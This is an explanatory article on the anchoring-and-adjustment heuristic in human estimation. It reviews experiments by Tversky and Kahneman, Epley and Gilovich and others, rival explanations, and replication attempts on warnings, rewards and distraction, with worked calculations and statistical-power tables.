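# The anchoring-and-adjustment heuristic: why people start from their own first answer and stop adjusting too soon

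## What anchoring and adjustment means

Anchoring and adjustment is a way of estimating an unknown value. A person starts from a value that comes to mind, recognises that it is wrong, and adjusts it until it seems acceptable. Psychologists class this as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that often works well but errs in a predictable direction. In this case, people stop adjusting too soon, so their answers stay too close to the starting value.

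Suppose a woman has to tell a visitor how long the drive to the airport will take on a Friday afternoon. She has never made the trip at that hour, but she knows it takes 40 minutes on an empty road. Forty minutes is her anchor, the value her judgement starts from. It can't be right for a Friday, so she considers 45 minutes and then 50, but both seem too short. At 55 she thinks the drive might really take that long, and she gives the visitor that figure. If the visitor had asked for every answer she would accept, she would have said anything from 55 to 90 minutes.

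Those acceptable answers form her plausible range, and her estimate is at the bottom of it. The movement from 40 to 55 is the adjustment. A stopping rule is the condition that ends adjustment, and in the main version of the account people stop at the first value that seems plausible. If Friday drives take about 70 minutes, her adjustment was insufficient because it ended too close to the anchor. Relative adjustment expresses the shortfall as the share of the distance from the anchor to the correct value that an estimate covers. She covered 15 of the 30 minutes, or half.

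The 40 minutes is a self-generated anchor, because she came up with it herself. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich distinguish self-generated anchors as ones the judge knows to be wrong but close. Their best-known examples are 0°C for the freezing point of vodka and 1776 for the year of George Washington's election. If the visitor had asked whether the drive takes more or less than three hours, the three hours would have been a provided anchor, one that somebody else supplies. Anchors can also be something other than numbers. When people judge how someone else will take an ambiguous message, they may start from their own reading of it, which is an egocentric anchor. If they then adjusted too little, they would overestimate how closely other people's perceptions match their own, an error called egocentric bias.

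### The effect and the explanation

The word "anchoring" refers both to a finding and to a theory that explains it, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. The finding, usually called the anchoring effect, is that people's estimates end up near a number they considered beforehand. The theory is that people start at that number and adjust too little. *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review by Chapman and Johnson (2000), separates three uses of the term: a procedure in which an experimenter shows people an uninformative number, the result that their judgements move toward it, and the mental process that produces the result. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack go further and use "anchoring" only to describe the direction of an influence, leaving the mechanism open.

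An anchor can therefore affect a judgment even if no adjustment takes place. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues recount, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though the demand came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. We can't tell from the sentences alone whether these judges started at 34 months and adjusted downward, or whether the number made the graver facts of the case stand out and they chose a sentence to fit those facts, without adjusting from any starting point.

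In the experiments that made the idea famous, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

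A gap of 20 percentage points from a number that plainly had no bearing on the question is strong evidence that the number influenced people's answers. It is weaker evidence that they reached those answers by adjusting from the number, partly because the instructions told them to move from it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have done so without being told.

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the participants produced the starting value themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and the other saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so the students presumably worked out the first few steps and guessed upward from there. The first four numbers multiply to 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one. The median estimate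 was 512 for the rising sequence and 2,250 for the falling one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

Both groups' estimates were far too low, and the group with the lower partial product gave the lower estimates. The shortfall alone could mean only that people underestimate how fast such products grow. The difference between the groups is better evidence of anchoring, because both were estimating the same quantity and their tasks differed only in the order of the numbers. If a student stopped at 24 and then answered 512, the relative adjustment was just over 1 per cent. But nobody recorded where the students stopped multiplying, so even in this experiment the anchor and the adjustment are inferred from the final answers.

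### Where adjustment stops

Tversky and Kahneman reported that adjustments are typically insufficient but did not explain in detail why. A person who can tell that 40 minutes is too short could overshoot as easily as undershoot, and the stopping rule explains why people typically undershoot.

Someone estimating a temperature might start from an anchor of 0 degrees and consider any value from −30 to −10 plausible. Zero is outside that range, so the person adjusts downward, say by 5 degrees at a time, and stops at −10, the first plausible value, without considering the equally plausible values below it. If the correct temperature is −20, the person has adjusted only half as far as needed. A second person with the same knowledge but an anchor of −50 would adjust upward in the same steps and stop at −30. Their estimates would differ by 20 degrees, the full width of the range, even though they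 agree about which temperatures are plausible.

If people follow this rule, low and high anchors should leave them further apart when the plausible range is wider. How far the anchor lies beyond the edge of the range should hardly matter, because a person who starts at +40 also stops at −10, only after more steps. The size of the steps matters a little, because someone who moves 4 degrees at a time from 0 tests −4 and −8 and stops at −12, slightly inside the range. The rule produces a bias only where the truth usually lies deeper in the range than its near edge; if the correct temperature were −10, stopping early would give exactly the right answer.

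The psychologist George Quattrone is credited with the near-edge idea, that people adjust until they are just within the range of plausible values. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) cites a 1984 work by Quattrone and three co-authors for the explicit proposal, though Chapman and Johnson date that work to 1981. It also tested the idea and found a larger anchoring effect for questions with a broad plausible range, as the rule requires. Later authors cite an earlier paper, *Overattribution and unit formation* (Quattrone, 1982), as a source of the multi-stage theory of adjustment. It reported two experiments with 112 undergraduates on how people explain someone else's behaviour. Observers could attribute the behaviour too heavily to the situation and then adjust too little for what they knew of the person's dispositions.

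Epley and Gilovich centred their own account in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) on the rule that people stop adjusting at the first plausible value, though people who are able and willing to look for a more accurate answer may continue past it. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson describe the resulting sequence in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010). People decide whether the true value is above or below the anchor, think of a first value in that direction, and keep adjusting until they reach one that seems good enough.

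Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe the same sequence as a loop of testing, operating, testing again and exiting, and they put a version of it into a formula. If every move has size *s*, a pause of length *p* precedes each move, and a person makes at most *n* moves, then the total adjustment after time *t* is

adjustment(*t*) = *s* × ⌊*t*/*p*⌋ while *t* is less than *n* × *p*, and *s* × *n* from then on,

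where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of completed moves. With moves of 5 minutes and a pause of 2 seconds, the woman planning the airport drive would have adjusted by 10 minutes after 5 seconds and would reach her 15 minutes after 6. Interrupt her early and her answer should lie closer to 40. In four experiments with 898 participants, Röseler and colleagues found no such effect of time. That result counts against the formula, but it reaches the stopping rule only indirectly. All the anchors were provided ones, and in the formula a fixed number of moves ends the process, with no plausible range in it at all.

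### Selective accessibility and the doubts about adjustment

In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival explanation, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. In this account, which involves no adjustment, a person comparing a quantity with an anchor tests whether the two are equal by searching memory for facts that suggest they are. For example, someone who is asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65 per cent of the United Nations may recall that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than one can easily list. When they then estimate the percentage, those facts come to mind most readily, so their estimate will be high.

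Some of the evidence measured memory directly. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, and then had to recognise words as quickly as they could. They were faster with words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after the high anchor, and with words such as "VW" after the low one. Strack and Mussweiler asked students to compare the height of the Brandenburg Gate with either 150 or 25 metres and then estimate its height or its width; other students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates after the high and low anchors differed by about 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, the gap fell to about 0.24. The number alone should have affected both estimates equally, whereas facts about height would be of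 little use for judging width. The experiment had only 32 participants, eight per group, so it is weak evidence for such a precise pattern.

Selective accessibility also explained cases that the stopping rule could not. Strack and Mussweiler pointed to an experiment in which plausible list prices, from $65,900 to $83,900, influenced valuations of a house actually listed at $74,900. An anchor inside the plausible range passes the first test, so a person following the rule has no reason to move from it, and the theory doesn't predict how far the person will adjust.

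Other results also counted against the adjustment account. If people stop adjusting because thinking takes effort, paying them for accuracy should move their answers further from the anchor. Yet Chapman and Johnson counted three studies in which incentives made no difference and one in which they made a marginal one. In experiments that tracked a cursor as people moved it along a response scale, longer movements did not go with smaller anchoring effects. Perhaps the hardest finding to explain by adjustment came from Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995, and Chapman and Johnson (1999) gave it considerable weight in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest with no anchor. The value that 15 per cent of that group had fallen below became the low anchor for a new group. If the anchor had no influence, about 15 per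 cent of the new group should have judged the true height to be lower still. Far more did, and they did so while answering the comparison question, before anyone had asked them for an estimate that they could adjust.

By 2000 Chapman and Johnson called the effect well established and the adjustment mechanism "more questionable". A year later, in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich wrote that a consensus seemed to be emerging that anchoring involves no adjustment, and they called it premature.

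The Everest result shows that an anchoring effect can arise without adjustment, but it doesn't prove that adjustment never happens. Nearly all the evidence came from provided anchors, where people often have no idea whether the number is too high, too low or about right. The airport driver, by contrast, knows from the outset that 40 minutes is wrong and in which direction. The two explanations are also compatible. As Simmons and colleagues note, a person could recall facts that favour the anchor and also adjust away from it. Röseler and colleagues now describe selective accessibility as falsified, but its failure would not prove that people adjust.

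### What a test of the account must show

An experiment that finds estimates near an anchor therefore establishes only the anchoring effect. To support the anchoring-and-adjustment account, researchers need evidence that people adjust, such as reports of starting at a value and working away from it. They can also test moderators, which are factors, such as time pressure or a reward, that make an effect larger or smaller. If adjusting takes effort, a reward for accuracy should lengthen the adjustment and a distraction should shorten it.

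Researchers must also show that the adjustment falls short. They can compare people's estimates with the correct answer, or compare the estimates of people who started from different anchors on the same question. The first method can mislead because people may be misinformed. Someone who believes that vodka freezes at −5°C will give an answer too close to zero however thoroughly they adjust.

The hardest part is to show that the stopping rule is what makes people adjust too little. They might instead run out of time or patience. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people dislike large corrections as such. Its participants adjusted less after considering whether an outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. Quattrone's finding about broad ranges also fits more than one theory, since people who are unsure of an answer should rely more on the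 facts an anchor brings to mind. A direct test requires asking people for their plausible range as well as their estimate, then checking whether the estimate lies near the edge nearest the anchor or closer to the middle.

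## Estimating Washington's election year and the freezing point of vodka

Few people know what year George Washington was elected president, but most Americans know that the United States declared independence in 1776, so the election must have come later. Most people also know that water freezes at 0°C (32°F) and that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, so vodka must freeze below 0°C. Epley and Gilovich opened the 2002 book chapter version of *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* with these two examples, and they based their case for adjustment on questions like these. In each case, the anchor comes to mind because it is a familiar fact close to the unknown one.

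Their other questions work in the same way. Inbar and Gilovich (2011), in *Angry (or Disgusted), but Adjusting?*, used seven questions from the earlier experiments, including how many days Mars takes to orbit the Sun, where people tend to start from 365, and the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, where they tend to start from 212°F. Because an experimenter can't see where someone starts, participants said after the last question whether they knew the intended anchor for each one and whether they had thought of it while answering. Inbar and Gilovich counted an answer only if both replies were yes, a rule taken from Epley and Gilovich.

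The rule excludes many people's answers. In the first experiment, 491 of the 791 possible answers from 113 participants counted, or 62 per cent. On the Mars question 93 people had used the anchor, but on the Washington question only 57 had, about half. Results from such questions therefore describe only the people who start from the expected fact.

### What people say they are doing

In the first study in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants had to find their own anchor for some questions and were given one for others. According to Dowd's (2009) master's thesis, they put their thoughts into words as they worked toward an answer. They mentioned adjustment only when they had generated the anchor themselves.

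That contrast fits the view that people adjust from their own anchors and that provided anchors influence them in some other way. In a typical report, though, a participant might say that independence came in 1776, that the election must have been a bit later, and that 1782 sounds about right. This gives a starting point, a direction and an answer, but no values in between. Someone who jumped straight from 1776 to 1782 could say the same thing as someone who considered and rejected 1778 and 1780, so reports like this one are evidence of adjustment but not of repeated testing.

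The reports might also be stories that people construct to justify an answer. Someone who has no idea how they arrived at 1782 can still see that 1776 is the obvious reason to offer. The comparison with provided anchors is some evidence against this. If participants simply named the nearest available number as their starting point, they should have named the experimenter's number too, since they had just considered it. But they may not have realized that they were relying on that number, or may have been unwilling to admit it because an arbitrary number is a less respectable starting point than a fact about American history. Dowd concludes from the reports that adjustment from self-generated anchors is conscious and deliberate, which follows only if the reports are accurate.

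The same uncertainty affects the rule for counting answers, because it too depends on what people say after they have answered. Someone who guessed 1779 will readily agree that they were thinking of 1776, while someone who guessed 1801 may decide, on seeing their answer, that 1776 had little to do with it. If the experimenter then drops the second person, the remaining answers will lie closer to the anchor than the full set, even though everyone replied honestly. Dowd also complains that these studies never measured people's own anchors directly. Asking participants to write down the first number that occurs to them would solve that problem, though it might also make them rely on that number more.

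### Nodding and shaking the head

In Epley and Gilovich's next two studies, which did not rely on participants' descriptions of their own thoughts, participants answered questions while nodding or shaking their heads. The head movements were based on earlier research in which nodding made people more inclined to agree with whatever they were thinking. If people reach an estimate by testing one value after another, that inclination should affect each test.

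Suppose two people with the same vague knowledge of the period start from 1776 and consider 1780. The one who is nodding feels some agreement and settles on 1780, while the one who is shaking her head feels some doubt, moves on, and answers 1784. Nodding should therefore end the adjustment earlier and leave the estimate closer to the anchor.

In both studies in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, participants who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor than participants who shook their heads, again only with self-generated anchors. This is better evidence than the verbal reports, because a head movement carries no information about American history and participants had no obvious reason to connect it with their estimates. The lack of an effect with anchors supplied by someone else also counts against a simple version of selective accessibility. If people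 reached every estimate by recalling facts that suit the anchor, nodding should have made those facts more convincing whoever had supplied the number.

However, the result could have other explanations. Nodding might increase people's attachment to the anchor itself. Someone who nods while thinking of 1776 may give that year more weight and then make a single, smaller jump away from it, without testing a series of values. The difference between nodders and shakers also doesn't show by itself whether nodding shortened the adjustment or shaking prolonged it. Dowd classes the head movements as a form of mental load, but this fits the result poorly because distraction should shorten the adjustment. Nodding would therefore have to be more distracting than shaking, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

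The lack of any effect with provided anchors is also ambiguous. People may not adjust from these anchors at all. Or some participants may think the experimenter's number is too high while others think it is too low. Shaking the head would then lower the first group's estimates and raise the second group's, and the average would hardly change. Simmons and colleagues developed this objection and ran experiments on provided anchors.

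Nobody outside the original research group appears to have repeated the head-movement experiments with numerical questions. Epley, Gilovich, Keysar and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to judgements about other people, but Epley and Gilovich had also worked on the original experiments. An effect in which an irrelevant bodily movement shifts a judgement needs independent replication before it deserves much confidence.

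The experiments by Inbar and Gilovich come closest to a repetition, although they changed people's emotions instead of their head movements. Participants watched a film clip that made them either angry or afraid and then answered the seven questions. The angry participants adjusted more than the frightened ones by 0.39 standard deviations, a fairly small difference with a *p*-value of 0.04. Anger usually comes with a feeling of certainty and fear with uncertainty. The result matched the prediction that certainty would make people more confident that adjusting was right, and so adjust further. Certainty could also plausibly have worked like nodding and led people to accept an early value, but the result went the other way. In a second experiment with 84 participants, disgust led to more adjustment than sadness, by 0.66 standard deviations, and the emotions made no such difference when the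 experimenter provided the anchor.

Inbar and Gilovich reconcile this with the earlier studies by suggesting that people nod at particular values, whereas an emotion affects their confidence in the whole procedure. That may be right, but they had acknowledged beforehand that existing theory allowed either outcome, so the direction of the effect is not much of a test. The direction also varied by question. In the first experiment, angry participants adjusted more on four questions and less on the other three, including Washington and vodka. The more useful finding is that the effect, like that of nodding, appeared only with self-generated anchors, though the problem of opposite directions applies here too.

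### How far the estimates fall short

These findings don't show that people adjust too little, since a person could test values one by one, stop sooner when nodding, and still be right on average. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich compared people's estimates with the correct answers and with the estimates of people who had started from different anchors. By both measures, the adjustments tended to be insufficient.

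For the Mars question, the anchor is 365 days and the correct answer is 687, so a full adjustment would be 322 days. In Inbar and Gilovich's first experiment, the frightened participants gave a mean estimate of 532 days. This was 167 days from the anchor, a relative adjustment of 52 per cent. The angry participants' mean estimate was 558 days, a relative adjustment of 60 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for the five questions on which Inbar and Gilovich published mean answers, using standard reference values as the correct answers.

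| Question | Anchor | Mean, frightened | Mean, angry | Correct answer | Relative adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days Mars takes to orbit the Sun | 365 | 532 | 558 | 687 | 52% and 60% |
| Boiling point of water on Mount Everest (°F) | 212 | 179 | 176 | about 160 | 64% and 69% |
| Number of US states in 1840 | 50 | 33 | 31 | 26 | 73% and 77% |
| Year the last of Jesus's apostles died | 0 | 70 | 68 | about 100, by tradition | 70% and 68% |
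| Year the second European explorer after Columbus landed in the West Indies | 1492 | 1506 | 1518 | 1499 | over 100% |

On four of the five questions, people stopped adjusting too soon, after covering between about half and three-quarters of the distance to the correct answer. On the fifth, the explorer question, they went too far. Alonso de Ojeda reached Hispaniola in 1499, seven years after Columbus, but the mean estimates were 14 and 26 years after. A few very late guesses may have pulled those means up. Even so, the question shows how much the result depends on which questions the researchers choose, because people who adjust as they usually do will overshoot an answer that is unusually close to the anchor.

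The two best-known questions are missing from the table because participants moved in both directions from the anchor. Some evidently thought that vodka freezes at a higher temperature than water, or that Washington won office before 1776. Inbar and Gilovich therefore reported only the average distance between the answer and the anchor. For vodka, it was 30°F among the frightened participants and 26°F among the angry ones. The true distance is about 49°F for vodka of ordinary strength. For Washington, the averages were 12.6 and 8.7 years, respectively. The first presidential election ran from December 1788 into early 1789, 12 or 13 years after independence, so the frightened group moved about as far on average as they should have, though not all of them in the right direction. Some participants did not know which way to adjust on these questions, although the definition of a self-generated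 anchor assumes that people do.

Mistaken beliefs could also have produced some of these shortfalls. Comparing people who started from different anchors largely avoids this problem, because if they all have roughly the same knowledge and their answers still differ according to the starting point, the starting point must be responsible. But experimenters can't assign self-generated anchors at random, as they can with numbers from a wheel of fortune, and people who think of different facts may also know different things about the quantity. The comparison is still better evidence than the shortfalls, because an error that everyone shares can't make answers differ by starting point.

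### Estimates near the edge of the range

Studies 1a and 1b of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* tested whether people adjust too little because they stop at the first plausible value they reach. Epley and Gilovich compared estimates with ranges of plausible values and found that the estimates lay close to the end of the range nearest the anchor, as this explanation predicts.

Suppose a participant answers 540 days to the Mars question and would have accepted anything from 520 to 800. Her estimate is 20 days into a 280-day range, or 7 per cent of the way across from the near edge. If she had been aiming for the middle, she would have said 660. The method compares her estimate with her own beliefs, so it works even if those beliefs about Mars are wrong.

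Three years later, Dowd still maintained that nobody had directly tested the idea that people stop adjusting at the near edge. That seems too harsh, since Studies 1a and 1b tested its most distinctive prediction. But the objection is partly right if it means that the studies did not observe the stopping itself, because an estimate can end up near the edge of a range without any step-by-step adjustment.

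This could happen if people's beliefs are lopsided. A man who knows that Washington's election came after 1776 has a firm lower limit but no definite upper one. He might think 1780 the most likely year, 1790 possible and 1800 just about conceivable. He would then give 1777 to 1800 as his range and 1780 as his estimate. That estimate is 13 per cent of the way into the range, though he never tested a series of values. Many of the questions have this shape, because the fact that supplies the anchor also rules out everything on one side of it.

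Having people approach the same range from the other side would distinguish the two accounts. Someone who started from a date after 1800 and worked backward should stop near 1800 under the stopping rule, but should still say 1780 if they simply report the most likely year. The comparison of different anchors in *Are adjustments insufficient?* matters for interpreting the later studies because it indicates that the starting point affects the answer, which lopsided beliefs alone would not explain. A stronger test would combine the two methods by varying the anchor and measuring the range for the same question.

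Selective accessibility is harder to rule out than Epley and Gilovich suggest. They argue, in Dowd's account, that people don't look for facts that support a self-generated anchor because they don't need to test it as a possible answer. Yet people can be influenced by numbers they could reject at once. The chapter version of *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* cites an experiment in which people asked whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 140 then estimated that he lived to about 67, while those asked about the age of 9 estimated about 50. If an impossible age can affect what comes to mind, so can 1776. Thinking of that year may remind people that Washington was a general in the Revolutionary War, which may make an early election seem more likely. Selective accessibility would not explain why nodding affects only self-generated anchors, but it could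 contribute to estimates near the edge of the plausible range.

A different challenge accepts that people adjust in steps but rejects the stopping rule. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, worked with three co-authors on a mathematical model in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. The person is more likely to accept the change if the new value is more probable than the old one, so the estimate drifts toward likely values but sometimes takes a step back. With enough steps it would be right on average wherever it started. But every step takes time, and in the model the number of steps, *n*, is the one that minimises

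expected error after *n* steps + *n* × cost of one step.

In an invented example, the expected error on the Mars question is 160 days with no steps, then 100, 70, 55 and 48 days after one, two, three and four steps. If each step counts as much as 20 days of error, the totals are 160, 120, 110, 115 and 128. The total is lowest after two steps, so it is best to stop there, with an expected error of 70 days, even though more steps would reduce the error further. The estimate stays biased toward the anchor, and the procedure includes no check on whether it has just become plausible.

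Lieder's model and the stopping rule therefore both allow for estimates near the edge, but they predict different results for anchors that are further away. Under the stopping rule, the anchor's distance should hardly matter. In Lieder's model, people fix the number of steps in advance, so they should end up further from the truth when they start further away. Lieder cites experiments in which the bias did grow with the anchor's distance, at least until the anchor became unrealistic. This supports the model over the stopping rule, although the experimenters chose the anchors, and people may treat their own differently.

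The ranges may be inaccurate, because people evidently find it hard to say how uncertain they are. In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) asked people for ranges that they were 50 or 90 per cent confident contained the true value, and noted that such ranges often contain it less frequently than people expect. The wording of the request also affects where an estimate appears to lie within the range. A participant who answers 540 days might give 520 to 620 when asked for a range she is fairly confident of, and 500 to 900 when asked for every value she could accept. Her estimate is 20 per cent of the way into the first range and 10 per cent into the second. The order of the questions could matter as well. Someone who has already given an estimate may build the range around it, which would put the estimate nearer the middle and hide the effect that Epley and Gilovich were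 looking for.

Independent replications could settle some of these doubts, but they are scarce here too. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists two for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* in its atlas of replications. Both concern the paper's experiments on whether warnings and distraction change the adjustment, and neither repeats Study 1a or 1b.

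## Whether warnings, rewards and distraction change the adjustment

Someone who starts from 365 days on the Mars question and answers 540 could have adjusted further. If it takes effort to think of each further value and test it, how far she moves from 365 should depend on how hard she is able and willing to think. She should move further if she is offered a cash prize for accuracy, is warned that first thoughts mislead people, or generally likes hard problems. She should stop closer to 365 if she has to remember a string of letters at the same time.

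The stopping rule alone doesn't predict that warnings, rewards or distraction will change the adjustment, because a person who stops at the first plausible value will stop there whether or not money is at stake. The prediction comes from Epley and Gilovich's exception for people who are both able and willing to search for a better answer. A reward should make people more willing to search, and distraction should make them less able to. The exception also implies that distraction may have little effect. Distraction can only hold back people who would otherwise have gone past the first plausible value, unless it also makes people accept values they would normally reject.

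Lieder's model, in which people weigh the expected error against the cost of another step, makes the same predictions for a different reason. In the invented Mars example, stopping after two steps was best. If a prize makes every day of error count double, the totals of error and cost for zero to four steps become 320, 220, 180, 170 and 176. Three steps are then best, and the expected error falls from 70 days to 55. If a distraction doubles the cost of a step instead, the totals are 160, 140, 150, 175 and 208. One step is then best, with an expected error of 100 days. Experiments with rewards and distractions therefore can't easily distinguish this model from the stopping rule, but they do test the assumption that adjusting takes effort.

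### The original experiments

Earlier research had found that neither rewards nor warnings reduced the anchoring effect. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich argued that this research had used the wrong kind of anchor. If a provided anchor works by bringing one-sided facts to mind, thinking harder about those facts won't correct the answer. But if people adjust from an anchor they generated themselves, thinking harder should help. In their two experiments, rewards and warnings affected answers only when the anchor was self-generated, which fitted this argument.

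The warning experiment was small. For their 2019 research poster, *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris asked 48 people in a large train station in the Boston area six questions of each kind. If half of them received the warning, each group had only 24 people, and the observed difference between the groups would have to be fairly large, about 0.58 standard deviations, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect is modest, any significant result from an experiment this small will therefore exaggerate it.

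Studies 2a to 2c of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* added three moderators. Study 2a concerned need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The other two studies used distraction (cognitive load) and alcohol. According to Lieder, need for cognition correlated with how far people adjusted, and distraction and alcohol both reduced the adjustment.

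Some of these findings support the effort account better than others. Need for cognition is a trait, so the experimenters could not assign it at random, and people who enjoy thinking may also know more. A participant who remembers that Mars has a much longer year than the Earth will give an answer further from 365 without testing any more values. Alcohol may make people less critical as well as less able to concentrate. Inbar and Gilovich group it with nodding because both make people more willing to accept the values they consider first. That would shorten the adjustment even if each step took no effort. Distraction is the clearest of the three tests because the experimenter decides who is distracted, and distraction has no obvious connection with agreeing or disagreeing.

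### Three attempts to repeat the warning experiment

Smith and Norris put the original questions to 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents in person. They registered the studies in advance and randomly assigned people to receive a warning or not. Those who received it read about an estate agent who values a house by first thinking of the last one she assessed, and learned that this could make her valuation too high or too low. They then read an instruction not to "anchor too much on the first information that comes to your mind" and to adjust their estimates.

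With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, had no influence in another and reduced adjustment in the third. Across all three, it accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in how far people adjusted (*p* = 0.093). With provided anchors, it accounted for 0.2 per cent, and the results were similar in all three samples. Smith and Norris concluded that the warning had no overall influence on adjustment.

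This failure is surprising because the warning asked people to do what the researchers were measuring. Participants could have complied without any extra thought by naming a number a little further from the anchor, so even a positive result would have been weak evidence that adjustment takes effort. Perhaps participants believed they had already adjusted enough. The warning told them to adjust but not how far, and someone who had just moved from 1776 to 1782 may well have thought it didn't apply to them.

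With self-generated anchors, the warning's effect varied between the samples by more than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.001). The effort account doesn't explain why a warning should make any group adjust less. A defender of the original finding could argue that warnings work on some people in some settings, and that travellers at a station differ greatly from students at a computer. That argument would be more convincing if somebody could predict which groups a warning should help.

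The poster compares people who were warned with people who were not, but reports no separate test of whether the estimates were biased toward the anchors. It therefore counts as evidence against the idea that a warning changes the anchoring effect, but not as further evidence for the effect itself.

### Distraction and the enjoyment of thinking

*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications with 657 participants in total. The researchers tested these three factors with both self-generated and provided anchors. The anchoring effect was robust, but they found no evidence that any of the factors changed it for either type of anchor.

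Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) had also reported on Study 2a separately, in *Results Report*, and called their study a "close replication attempt". FORRT's atlas entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* records the 2022 report as a failure and the 2024 paper as mixed, presumably because the anchoring effect held up and the moderators did not. The atlas also quotes the 2022 report as finding evidence against an effect of forewarning, which is odd, since Study 2a concerned need for cognition. Seven of the report's ten authors also worked on the 2024 paper, and the two may share data, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent failures. The failure to replicate the effect of warnings is better supported, because Smith and Norris reached the same conclusion with their own participants.

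Unreliable measurement may also explain the result for need for cognition. In his dissertation, *Anchoring Effects*, Röseler (2021) combined the available studies of eight traits, including cognitive ability, self-control and the Big Five personality traits. He found no evidence that any of them made people more or less susceptible to anchoring. He thought the most likely reason was that researchers cannot measure an individual's susceptibility reliably. If the same person looks highly susceptible on one set of questions and hardly susceptible on the next, no trait can predict the score well.

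A standard formula shows how much this matters. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second),

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation between need for cognition and adjustment is 0.40, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the measure of adjustment has a reliability of 0.10. The expected correlation is then only 0.11. A study of 200 people would miss a correlation that small more often than it found it.

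Low reliability therefore makes the failed replications less damaging to the idea that keen thinkers adjust more. But it also makes the original finding less trustworthy. A measure this noisy would have made a clear correlation hard to find in Epley and Gilovich's study too, so the one they found is more likely to have been luck. The problem matters much less for studies of warnings and distraction, because they compare group averages, where individual noise largely cancels out.

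*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, gives some support for an effect of distraction. It found that cognitive load made the anchoring effect larger, though it used provided anchors. This result is hard to reconcile with Röseler and colleagues, who found no such effect with either kind of anchor, and with Epley and Gilovich, who had argued that effort matters only for anchors that people generate themselves.

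### How small an effect the studies could find

A replication that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found the effect had there been one. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference. With two equal groups of *n* people each, and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the difference has to be at least about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The table applies this formula to the studies that compared two groups. It assumes that the groups were equal in size and, for Röseler and colleagues, that the 657 participants were spread evenly over the three studies.

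| Study | Participants | Smallest difference it would usually detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Original warning experiment, *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* | 48 | 0.81 |
| Smith and Norris, each sample | 195 to 207 | about 0.40 |
| Smith and Norris, all samples together | 599 | 0.23 |
| Röseler and colleagues, each study | about 219 | 0.38 |
| Inbar and Gilovich, anger and fear | 111 | 0.53 |
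| Inbar and Gilovich, disgust and sadness | 78 | 0.63 |

The smallest effect of a warning that the original experiment, which tested 48 people at a station, could have reported as significant was 0.58 standard deviations. If the true effect were that large, each of Smith and Norris's three samples would have had about a 98 per cent chance of detecting it, so it is very unlikely that all three missed it. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, even when combined. The replications are therefore consistent with a slight benefit from warnings, but not with one large enough for the original experiment to detect.

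For need for cognition, a study of about 219 people would usually detect a correlation of 0.19 or more, which is small by the standards of psychology but larger than the 0.11 in the example above.

### Rewards

None of these replications repeated the reward experiment, but rewards now have better support than the other moderators. Lieder reports that Simmons and colleagues, a separate group of researchers, also found that paying people for accuracy made them adjust more from self-generated anchors. Warnings and need for cognition lack such independent confirmation. Rewards have usually made no difference with provided anchors, and Simmons and colleagues attributed this to people's uncertainty about which way to adjust.

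A reward is also a better test than a warning because it gives people a reason to be accurate without telling them that their first answer is biased or that they should move further from it. A participant who only wanted to please the experimenter couldn't tell from the offer which answer to give.

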